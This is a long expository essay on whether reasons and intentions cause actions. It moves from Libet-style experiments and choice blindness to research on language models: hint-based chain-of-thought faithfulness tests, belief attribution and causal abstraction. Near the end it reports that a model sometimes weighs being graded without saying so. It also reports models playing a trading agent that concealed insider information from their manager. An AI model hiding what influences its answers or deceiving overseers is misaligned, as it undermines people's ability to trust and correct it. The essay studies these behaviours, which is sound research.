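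*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reviews the evidence that conscious will is an illusion and offers alternative explanations for that evidence. If people judge when they decided to move partly by how the movement felt, changing that feeling might affect the results of experiments like Libet's. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) found no effect from moderate changes to bodily feedback, though larger changes might have had one.

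### Mele on urges, intentions and decisions

Alfred Mele replied to both Libet and Wegner by distinguishing mental states that Libet's instructions did not separate. Libet and colleagues asked students when they became aware of "wanting" to move, but also described this as an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision". An urge differs from an intention, because someone can have an urge to eat a second slice of cake and intend not to. A decision, in Mele's account, is the act of forming an intention, but people can also come to intend something without deciding, as when someone unlocks her front door out of habit.

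So the activity 535 ms before the movement could belong to an urge, or to a process that might lead to one, and the intention to move now could come later. Libet reported that students occasionally had urges to move that they didn't act on, which supports the distinction. Mele also points out that people waiting for a signal can press a button about a quarter of a second after it comes, so an intention to move now apparently doesn't need half a second to take effect. An intention that arises 200 ms before the muscles become active may therefore come early enough to cause the movement.

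The students also had an earlier intention, because they had consciously agreed to flick their wrists when they felt like it. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues on this basis that the conscious intention to move came before the readiness potential and only awareness of the exact timing came after it. This seems right about why the students moved at all, since a student who didn't intend to take part wouldn't have flicked her wrist 40 times in a row, whatever the last-moment urge did.

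### Experiments that change people's intentions

Psychologists have also tested whether intentions make this kind of difference outside the laboratory. Prestwich (2015) describes a review by Paschal Sheeran that covered 422 studies and 82,107 people, in which intentions accounted for an average of 28% of the variation in behaviour. But this correlation doesn't show that the intentions caused the behaviour. If people have run every morning for years, habit may explain both why they intend to run tomorrow and why they do it.

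Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. The treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 75% of the treated people had stronger intentions than the average person in the control group, and about 64% did more of what they intended. McDermott (2016) contrasts this with a 2012 meta-analysis by Ryan Rhodes and Lisa Dickau, which found a weaker link between changes in intention and changes in physical activity.

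People often fail to do what they intend, and Peter Gollwitzer has tried to reduce these failures with if-then plans, also called implementation intentions. Someone who intends to exercise might plan, "If it is Monday and I have finished work, then I will go to the pool." The situation is then meant to prompt the action without much further thought. In a 1997 study by Sheina Orbell and colleagues, some women who meant to examine their breasts during the next month wrote down when and where they would do it, and others didn't. Among those with strong intentions, all the women who made a plan followed through, compared with about half of the others. Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans in 2006 and found an average effect of d = 0.65.

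People make these plans consciously, even if nothing conscious happens just before they act. So if the plans work as Gollwitzer thinks, timing the last conscious urge can't settle whether conscious intentions affect what people do.

However, most of these treatments aren't interventions in Woodward's strict sense, because they may affect behaviour by some route other than the intention. A leaflet that makes someone intend to swim may also make her more confident and tell her where the pool is. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, by Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, covers 193 randomized tests of treatments aimed at things like attitudes and confidence, which might influence behaviour directly as well as through intentions. If-then plans are a cleaner test because both groups can start with the same goal and the same information, but writing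 down a time and place might work just as a reminder.

Even a treatment that changed no mental state except the intention to swim would have to change the brain too. The experiment therefore couldn't show what the intention contributes apart from its neural base, as Baumgartner pointed out in his objection to Woodward.

We could, however, look for people who have the same intention with a different neural base. If they went swimming just as often, that would support List and Menzies's claim that the intention, rather than its exact neural base, makes the difference. The randomized experiments are weak evidence for this, because strengthening an intention changes behaviour on average across people whose brains surely differ in detail. But the average could change even if the intention did very little in some brain states.

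### Which philosophical positions the results affect

Libet's result is most awkward for dualists who think that a conscious act of will starts each movement with no brain activity leading up to it. It gives little support to epiphenomenalism, because an intention could arise late and still affect the movement, or arise early and have no effect on it. Soon's result gives epiphenomenalism no more support, for the same reason.

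Schurger's model is compatible with the dualist view that the mind influences which of several physically possible outcomes occurs. Schurger and colleagues mention that someone once proposed a similar role for spontaneous brain activity, and that others ignored the idea because it was dualist. But the model fits the data with ordinary random noise, so explaining the data doesn't require a mind that influences the noise. Scalp recordings are also much too coarse to detect a small influence on individual nerve cells.

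None of the timing experiments refutes Davidson. He could say that a student flicked her wrist because she wanted to do what the researchers had asked and believed that this was a way of doing it. That desire and belief could cause her to move at some point, even if noise determined exactly when. Anscombe could give the same explanation without calling it causal. If someone asked the student why she was flicking her wrist, she would probably mention the experiment rather than an urge that arose a fifth of a second earlier.

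Experiments that change intentions pose a harder problem for Sehon, who denies that beliefs and desires cause behaviour. Because people are assigned at random, the groups don't otherwise differ systematically, yet the treated group does more of what the treatment made them intend. This makes the coincidence that Capraru complained of harder to dismiss. Sehon could say that the treatment changed people's brains and that their brains moved their bodies. Kim could agree, but would add that the intention is one of those brain states. An epiphenomenalist could also agree, and say that the change in the brain produced both the intention and the behaviour.

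## Whether the reasons agents state are the causes of what they do

Davidson argued that a person can have a reason that fits her action but didn't cause it. Psychologists can look for such cases by changing what causes people's choices and checking whether their stated reasons change too. If the choices change but the stated reasons don't, people are probably leaving out something that affected their choices.

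### Choosing among identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers suggested that it had influenced the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

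In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning a related pair doubled the frequency of answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. But the students gave reasons such as "Tide is the best-known detergent" or that they liked the box. People also cited things that had made no difference. Some of the students who read an extract from a novel had a version that described a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

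Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing what did. This is supported by the finding that people who only read about the experiments predicted much the same influences as participants had reported. On this view, a woman at a kerb who says she raised her arm because she wanted a taxi is probably right, but only because that is an obvious reason to raise an arm there.

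Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Newell and Shanks (2014) repeat a more serious objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, that position probably wasn't what people acted on. Shoppers tended to look at the stockings from left to right. Suppose they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair unless it seemed worse. With identical stockings, this rule always leads to the last pair. A shopper who followed it chose by quality, as she said, and position mattered only because it determined which pair she looked at last. Similarly, if someone views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, it would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

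*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics about introspection wrongly expect people to know what caused a decision process, when introspection is about the process itself.

Davidson could accept both points. The shopper's primary reason would be her desire to pick the best pair and her belief that this pair was the best. That belief could cause her choice even though it was false and she held it only because of the order in which she looked at the pairs. She would then be right about why she chose the pair but wrong about why it seemed better. However, nobody asked the shoppers whether they followed such a rule. The objection is also less convincing for the students who said they named Tide because they liked the box. Students who hadn't learned the word pair knew the same box, so liking it doesn't explain why learning the pair made the answer more likely.

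People seem to know something about what influences them. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. The researchers calculated from these decisions how much weight each doctor had given to 13 facts, such as age and cholesterol. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts of such weights, including her own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how she decided. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time, whereas guessing would have included it 25% of the time. In other experiments that Newell and Shanks cite, people predicted their own responses better than observers did, which is hard to explain if people know their own reasons only as an onlooker would.

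### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect individual people giving reasons that couldn't have been theirs. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

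The participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. When they missed the switch, they explained the choice they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they did their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. In a later version with jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the switches, and missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

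A participant who picked a blonde woman and later says she chose her for her dark hair can't be giving the reason for her original choice. But she has the wrong photograph in front of her, so she may be describing what she likes about the face in it. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) report in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* that when people missed a switch between investments, 62% of their responses kept to their original preferences and only 20% implied that their preferences had changed significantly. So people don't always make up reasons to suit the option they are given.

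Split-brain patients provide a more extreme example. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients a chicken's claw, which only the left half of his brain could see, and a snowy scene, which only the right half could see. When asked to pick related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Speech depends mainly on the left half of the brain, which hadn't seen the snow.

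He seems to have been sincere, so a reason given sincerely and fluently can still be wrong. But we can't infer from his case how often other people make this mistake, because a surgeon had cut the connection that could have carried information about the snow to the half of his brain that controls speech.

Causalists can easily explain these people's mistake, which is to cite one cause when the real cause was another. Non-causalists can often explain it too. Sehon, who explains actions by their goals, could point out that someone who wanted dark hair would have chosen the other woman. Kietzmann, who appeals to people's practical knowledge of their reasons, could reply that a participant might have known why she was pointing at a face as she did so, and lost track only after the switch. That is possible, but then what people say a few seconds later isn't a reliable guide to what they knew when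 they acted.

### Hints in questions to language models

Researchers have used a similar design with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text piece by piece, and the text so far affects what it writes next. Some models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The passage often reads like someone thinking aloud, but the answer may depend on something it leaves out.

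Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the basic test in 2023. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added features to their questions that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the positions of the answers. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned position. The usual version of the test now works like this:

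1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.
4. They repeat this with many questions and calculate how often the model acknowledges hints that changed its answer.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the test to two reasoning models. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download and run, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They also varied with the kind of hint, averaging 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion, for example.

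The rates also depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young had previously applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. So a small difference between two models in different studies may mean very little, though a difference as large as that between 39.7% and 89.9% probably reflects the models.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* includes more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and finds that models acknowledge wrong hints more often than correct ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that models hide their use of correct hints, because a model that gets a correct hint may work out the answer for itself and have no need to cite the hint. The newest models are also hard to compare with older ones, because many of the newest show only a summary of their reasoning,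 which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions.

The hints in these tests are artificial, so Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to everyday use. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as her political views, and asked for an opinion on a related matter, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The information was either in the user's own message or in material that the model had apparently looked up, such as her emails. Among the answers that agreed with her views, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to her. For all 15 models, this was more common when the information was in her message, and more common when it stated her preference outright than when the model had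 to infer it.

This doesn't mean that models hide what influenced them, any more than the shoppers did. A student might hear that her professor thinks the answer is C, go over the problem again, find an argument for C that convinces her, and write it down. The hint made her look for the argument, but the argument may have settled her answer. To find out whether the same could be true of a model, researchers have to change its reasoning, not just the question.

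### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Suppose that a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then answers 408. The text could be related to the answer in three ways:

- **The text causes the answer.** The model uses the 340 and the 68 that it wrote down to get 408.
- **The text and the answer have a hidden cause in common.** Other processes inside the model work out the answer while it is writing, and would have done so whatever it wrote.
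- **The text fits an answer that is already fixed.** The model has settled on 408 before it writes anything, and then writes steps that lead to 408.

Researchers can separate these by interfering with the text. One test is to cut it off near the beginning and make the model answer at once. Another is to keep the length the same but replace the text with something irrelevant, or change 340 to 350 and see whether the model answers 418. In simple cases the results should be:

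| | Cut the text short | Change or replace the text |
|---|---|---|
| The text causes the answer | Answer usually changes | Answer changes |
| Hidden common cause | Answer may change | Answer stays the same |
| Answer already fixed | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |

Cutting a model's written reasoning short may change the answer even if a hidden process produces the answer, because that process may need the time that writing takes. Replacing the reasoning with other text gives the model the same amount of time but removes the content.

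Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the written reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. How much the models' answers depended on this reasoning varied a lot between tasks, so it would be wrong to generalise that written reasoning does or doesn't cause answers. A model probably depends more on its written reasoning for a long calculation than for a question it could answer at once.

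A model may have used the text even if changing the text doesn't change its answer. It might notice that 17 × 20 isn't 350 and correct the mistake. Or it might have used the original text but had another way of getting the answer, like the expert assassin who would have shot if the apprentice hadn't. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether the answer depends on the text than of whether the text produced it.

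*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning that models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Across 71 such pairs, the two passages were on average 96% as similar as passages that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed to a statistically significant extent when its answer did. This suggests that something other than the written reasoning often changed the answer, although a small but important change, such as an added "not", may barely affect a similarity score.

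A model's written reasoning may correctly report what caused its answer even if the reasoning itself didn't cause it. When the woman at the kerb tells a stranger that she wanted a taxi, her arm is already up, so her words can't have raised it. On Davidson's view, what she says is still true, because her desire made her raise her arm and also helps to explain what she says about it. A model's reasoning could be accurate in the same way if a hidden common cause produced both the reasoning and the answer. Conversely, the reasoning might cause the answer and still leave out the most important influence. If a hint leads a model to write a bad argument for C, and the argument leads it to answer C, changing the argument would change the answer, but a reader of the argument wouldn't learn about the hint.

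### Whether models know what influences them

If models knew how they work, their explanations should help us predict their behaviour better than an outsider's explanations would. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by showing one model another model's answer and explanation, then asking it to predict how that other model would answer a related question. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested. The paper also concludes that models benefit from "privileged access to self-knowledge", information about themselves that an outside observer doesn't have.

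This resembles the evidence that people predict their own responses better than observers do, and it counts against the idea that a model's explanations are guesswork. But a model could have this advantage without observing its internal states. The same training produced its answers and its explanations, so they may match even if neither is a report on the other. Identical twins might likewise predict each other's choices unusually well without access to each other's thoughts.

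*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies influences that nobody planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that produced a random number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. Two quantities in the code were named "max" and "min", but the code could produce numbers higher than "max". When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 responses, so the names had apparently misled it.

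Karvonen and colleagues collected many cases like this and trained models to predict whether a given change to a question would change their own behaviour. The models became substantially better at predicting the effects of changes that weren't in their training, including the removal of hints. But training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that predicting one's own behaviour doesn't require introspection. A person could learn from experience that she tends to choose the last thing she looks at, without ever noticing it while she was choosing.

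Karvonen and colleagues also used three tools that try to describe a model's internal activity in words or as a list of features. None of them helped another model predict the effects of changes to the question. The descriptions usually included both the feature that had made the difference and the behaviour it led to, but for the tool they checked, only 0.6% of cases included a statement that one caused the other. Davidson's problem about reasons is similar. Even if we had a complete list of what the woman at the kerb wanted and believed, we wouldn't know whether she raised her arm for the taxi or for her shoulder.

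Anthropic has said that the reasoning Claude Opus 4.8 writes is a good reflection of what it does next. But Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Mythos 5, reports that it sometimes takes into account, without saying so, that someone may be grading it. Both claims come from the developer, and they are compatible, because a model's reasoning could be a good guide to what it will do in most situations and still omit something that matters in a few.

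### Predicting behaviour from stated reasons

How useful a stated reason is depends on what we want to predict. If a shopper says she chose a pair of stockings for its quality, we can expect her to choose a different pair if it is visibly better made. But we couldn't tell from her reason that she might choose differently if someone rearranged four identical pairs. Similarly, a model's reasoning about a medical question may help us predict how it will answer if the symptoms change, but not how it will answer if the user mentions that her doctor favours another diagnosis.

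Gema and colleagues tested whether reading a model's reasoning makes it easier to tell if its answers were shaped to suit the user's preferences. The judge was another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, which read the conversations and scored the answers. Given one answer that followed the user's preference and one that didn't, it would score the first higher about 70% of the time without seeing the reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the reasoning added one to two percentage points when the preference was in the user's own message, and made no clear difference when it was in something the model had looked up. A weaker judge gained slightly more from the reasoning in both cases.

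If we want to know whether a model would give a different user the same advice, it is therefore safer to change what it is told about the user and ask again than to read its reasoning. This is much easier with a model than with a person, because researchers can put the same question to a model 30 times with one detail changed, whereas a shopper who has already chosen her stockings will remember them. But we have to think of the right detail to change, and a stated reason is often the best clue.

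## Whether beliefs and goals explain and predict what artificial systems do

Suppose a program built on a language model manages a woman's diary and books her a taxi for six o'clock. We might say that it believed her meeting would end at six and wanted to get her home. This could mean only that the description helps us predict the program's behaviour, for example that it will book a later taxi if the meeting runs over. It could mean that a state inside the program represented the meeting as ending at six and caused the booking. Or it could mean that the program acted for a reason of its own, as the woman does when she hails a taxi herself. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and researchers have recently tested all three.

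### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the idea that predictive success is enough for a system to count as having beliefs and desires. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and expecting it to act accordingly. He held that, however a system works inside, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well in this way (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). Davidson likewise thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what someone believes, though he also thought that beliefs help to cause actions.

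If a system has beliefs whenever attributing them lets us predict its behaviour, machines may qualify too easily. We could predict a thermometer's reading by saying that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to tell us. Dennett replies that a system has beliefs only if treating it as a believer explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Nobody needs beliefs to explain a thermometer, because the expansion of the mercury explains its reading. A complete physical explanation of what a large language model writes would be too complicated for anyone to follow, so attributing beliefs to the model is more useful than it is for a thermometer. It would be odd, though, if a model stopped having beliefs as soon as someone found a simpler way to explain what it writes.

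*AI and World Models* (2026) maintains that language models have no beliefs, and that people think they do because they instinctively attribute a mind to anything that can hold a conversation. This instinct is a good reason to distrust our first impressions of chatbots, but it doesn't show that attributing beliefs to them leads to bad predictions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a problem with such predictions. Changing the text in front of a model easily changes what it seems to believe, whereas people and animals usually have steadier beliefs. Models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, so a model that writes that the Earth is flat may be writing as a character who thinks so.

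### Predicting many answers from one belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single inferred belief could predict a model's answers to many different questions. The three tasks were deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases, and they asked nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each case. Three questions were about likelihood, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease. The other 13 required a decision, and 12 of these included a rule or stated what the outcomes were worth.

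One question, for example, offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if he didn't. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain is:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

So it makes sense to accept only if p is above one third. In a second question, the model was told to recommend screening if the probability was at least 33.3%, and in a third it was told that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. Anyone who thought the patient had a 40% chance of disease should say yes to all three.

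Smolin and Wilder represented the belief as a number z between 0 and 1, and assumed that a model becomes more likely to say yes as z rises:

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and each question has its own α and β. If β is large, the model switches sharply from no to yes at a certain level of belief. The formula has to be simple because, with a complicated enough link between z and the answers, one number could encode any pattern of answers. For new cases, the researchers estimated z from a model's answers to the probability questions and used z to predict the model's decisions, or estimated z from the decisions and predicted the answers.

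For highly capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They were much worse for less capable models. A weak model's decisions followed its inferred belief only loosely, while the strongest models came close to acting on a fixed cut-off. Weaker models also often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. People show this inconsistency too, but it was largely absent in the strongest models.

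Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version of the formula to two tasks and used it to predict answers on the third, where the models were asked in a way that the fitting hadn't covered. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but not for the others. This is good evidence that we can predict what capable models do in tasks like these by attributing beliefs to them. However, a spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk from his age and medical history and compared it with the required threshold would pass the same tests. Dennett could say that the spreadsheet's formula explains its answers better than beliefs would, but Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The study also shows less about goals than about beliefs, because most of the decision questions supplied the goal.

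The inferred beliefs depended partly on the conversation. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities they then gave depended on which reasoning they had written. So if a capable model writes in one conversation that a patient probably has the disease, we can predict its decision about screening in that conversation fairly well, even if nobody has tested that wording. The prediction will be less reliable in a new conversation. The study covered only single decisions, so the prediction may also fail for tasks that take many steps.

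### Sentences in an agent's memory

To show that beliefs cause what a system does, we have to find something inside it that could be a belief. Fodor proposed that a theory attributes beliefs and desires if it describes states that meet three conditions: they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied; they have causal powers; and they largely fit everyday generalizations about beliefs and desires, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

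Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and use it to make plans, meet these conditions. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character in the town works like this:

1. The program records what the character observes as English sentences in a file, which also describes the character's goals.
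2. The language model rates how important the memories are, picks out the relevant ones and draws general conclusions from them.
3. The model uses these to write a plan for the day.
4. The character follows the plan, and the model revises it if something unexpected happens.

One character's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the character went round the whole town inviting people and asking what they would like to do at the party. The sentences in the file are true or false, they affect what the character does, and we can predict its behaviour from them in the everyday way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the character has beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, and that its language of thought is English.

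But a sentence could have effects unrelated to its meaning, like the soprano's word that shatters a glass. We could test for this by rewriting the file. If translating it into French didn't change what the character did, but replacing "party" with "funeral" changed it a lot, then the character's behaviour would depend on what the sentences mean and not just on how they are spelled. That still wouldn't show that the sentences are beliefs or desires. The meaning of a shopping list affects what someone buys, but the desire for milk belongs to the shopper. In Smallville, the language model reads the file as a shopper reads a list, so we also need to know what happens inside the model.

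Some theories rule out beliefs and desires in language agents, however well the agents' files work. Psychofunctionalists define mental states by their roles in a scientific theory of human thought, and language agents may be too different from us to have states with those roles. On another view, wanting something to happen means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that believing partly consists in dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system that felt nothing would be at best a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. That is plausible, but language agents are built on models trained on a huge collection of human writing, and we might be less confident about the aliens if they had been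 trained that way too.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs in a language model itself. They had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, move around a 9 × 9 grid of walls and open cells to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, wrote some reasoning and chose to go left, right, up or down. They analysed 3,194 of these choices.

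They estimated the model's beliefs by asking it separate questions about the same grid, such as whether the cell to its right was a wall. They also trained small programs called probes to work out its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were always right about the key and the door, even in situations left out of their training. They placed the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. After the reasoning, they were right about the key and the door about 89% of the time and placed the model within one cell 60.8% of the time.

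In three cases the model chose a move into a wall, although when asked it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases is a very small sample, and the separate question may have brought out information that the model hadn't used when it chose. But such mismatches are possible in principle, just as someone can know that a door opens outwards and still pull it.

To measure mismatches more generally, Okcu and colleagues inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each position. They then compared the action it took with the best action given its estimated belief. Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the model is in a cell where going up is worth 5 and going right is worth 1, and a 20% chance that it is in a cell where going up is worth 0 and going right is worth 4. The average values are:

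- up: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4
- right: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

If the model goes right, the gap between belief and action is 2.4. In the experiment, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes' estimates of its situation became less precise. The reasoning may therefore have improved how the model used its information rather than the information itself. However, the values inferred for the model predicted only 29.2% of its new choices before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values.

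The researchers also intervened on the model's written reasoning and its activations, but not on its answers to their questions. In one test, they gave the model reasoning it had written for a different choice. The model then assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched this reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally taken. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's current second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time if it had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the action it took without the added sentence, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no action changed the model's choice only 9.6% of the time.

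Changing the activations had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, which was no better than adding a random pattern. Replacing all the activations for the last few words of reasoning with those from a different choice produced that choice's action at most 20.8% of the time.

Text can affect what a model does only by changing its activations, so these results don't show that the text causes the action and the inner states don't. Okcu and colleagues also acknowledge that other edits might have worked. The activations they edited revealed how decided the model was, not where it took the walls to be. And telling a model which move is correct doesn't change only its beliefs about the grid. A better test would be to make the model represent a wall where there is none and check whether it goes around.

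### Swapping a state between two runs

Causal abstraction is a framework for tests like that. Researchers propose a simple series of steps by which a network might get from its input to its output, then check whether the network's internal states play the roles the hypothesis assigns them. They do this by copying an internal state from when the network processed one input and inserting it while the network processes another (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

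Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and then adds the third to the subtotal. We suspect that a group of neurons, G, holds the subtotal.

1. We give the network 2, 3 and 4, and it answers 9. The subtotal should be 5.
2. We give it 6, 2 and 9, and it answers 17. The subtotal should be 8.
3. We give it 2, 3 and 4 again, but put G into the state it was in during step 2.

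The new answer depends on what G holds:

| What G holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The subtotal | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Only the first number | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The final answer | 17 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

A single answer of 12 could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer. The simple hypothesis is an exact abstraction of the network if the prediction is always correct, and only approximately right if it is correct 90% of the time.

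In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that many ways of studying networks fit this framework, including edits to activations like Okcu's. They point out that researchers can measure and change the smallest parts of a network "with perfect precision and accuracy", which nobody can do with a brain. Andersen's laboratory could record some of a monkey's neurons while the animal planned to reach for something, but couldn't return the whole brain to the same state and change only the plan.

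With this precision, researchers can directly test what List and Menzies had to infer from those recordings. The pairs 6 + 2, 5 + 3 and 1 + 7 all give the subtotal 8, but each might put G into a slightly different state. If swapping in any of these states makes the network answer 12, then the subtotal, rather than the exact state of G, makes the difference to the answer.

But this wouldn't settle whether the subtotal is a cause in its own right. We can change it only by changing the activations in G, so Kim could still say that the activations do all the causing, or that the subtotal is whatever the three states have in common. The question about levels therefore remains even for a system whose every physical step we can inspect. Geiger and colleagues have a different aim. They say that in a sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that these facts don't help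 us understand it.

Swaps can still help us predict what a network will do outside the conditions in which we have tested it. Suppose two networks can both add any two numbers up to 20, but one has memorized the answers and the other works them out. If we treat both as knowing how to add, we will predict their answers equally well within that range, but only the second is likely to get 57 + 68 right. Studying their inner states might reveal the difference before we test them on larger numbers. However, the result of a swap covers only the kinds of input that researchers tried, and a network might handle others differently. A state can also have content without being a belief. To count as a belief on Fodor's conditions, the subtotal would also have to combine with goals in roughly the way that everyday psychology describes.

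### Whether an objective is the model's own

Deceiving someone, in the ordinary sense, involves trying to make them believe something you think is false. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov 2026) examines how much we can infer about a model's aims from behaviour that looks deceptive. The experiments used the models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

In one experiment, each model had to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option it had chosen, it gave answers spread across all ten over repeated runs. But the text up to that question was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and couldn't already have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. When the instructions specified the secret choice, the models assigned that option about 99.9% probability. So they could report a secret choice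 specified for them, but their reports of having made a choice themselves weren't evidence that they had.

In other experiments, Gemma and Qwen played Alpha, a trading program that had bought shares after receiving a tip about a merger that wasn't yet public. Alpha's manager, Amy, was going to ask whether it had received non-public information. Even when the answer made no difference to the profits, the models were more inclined to conceal the tip if Amy didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Whether the answer could mislead her therefore affected what they preferred to say. The effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the truthful answer was "Yes", but only 8 and 1 when it was "No".

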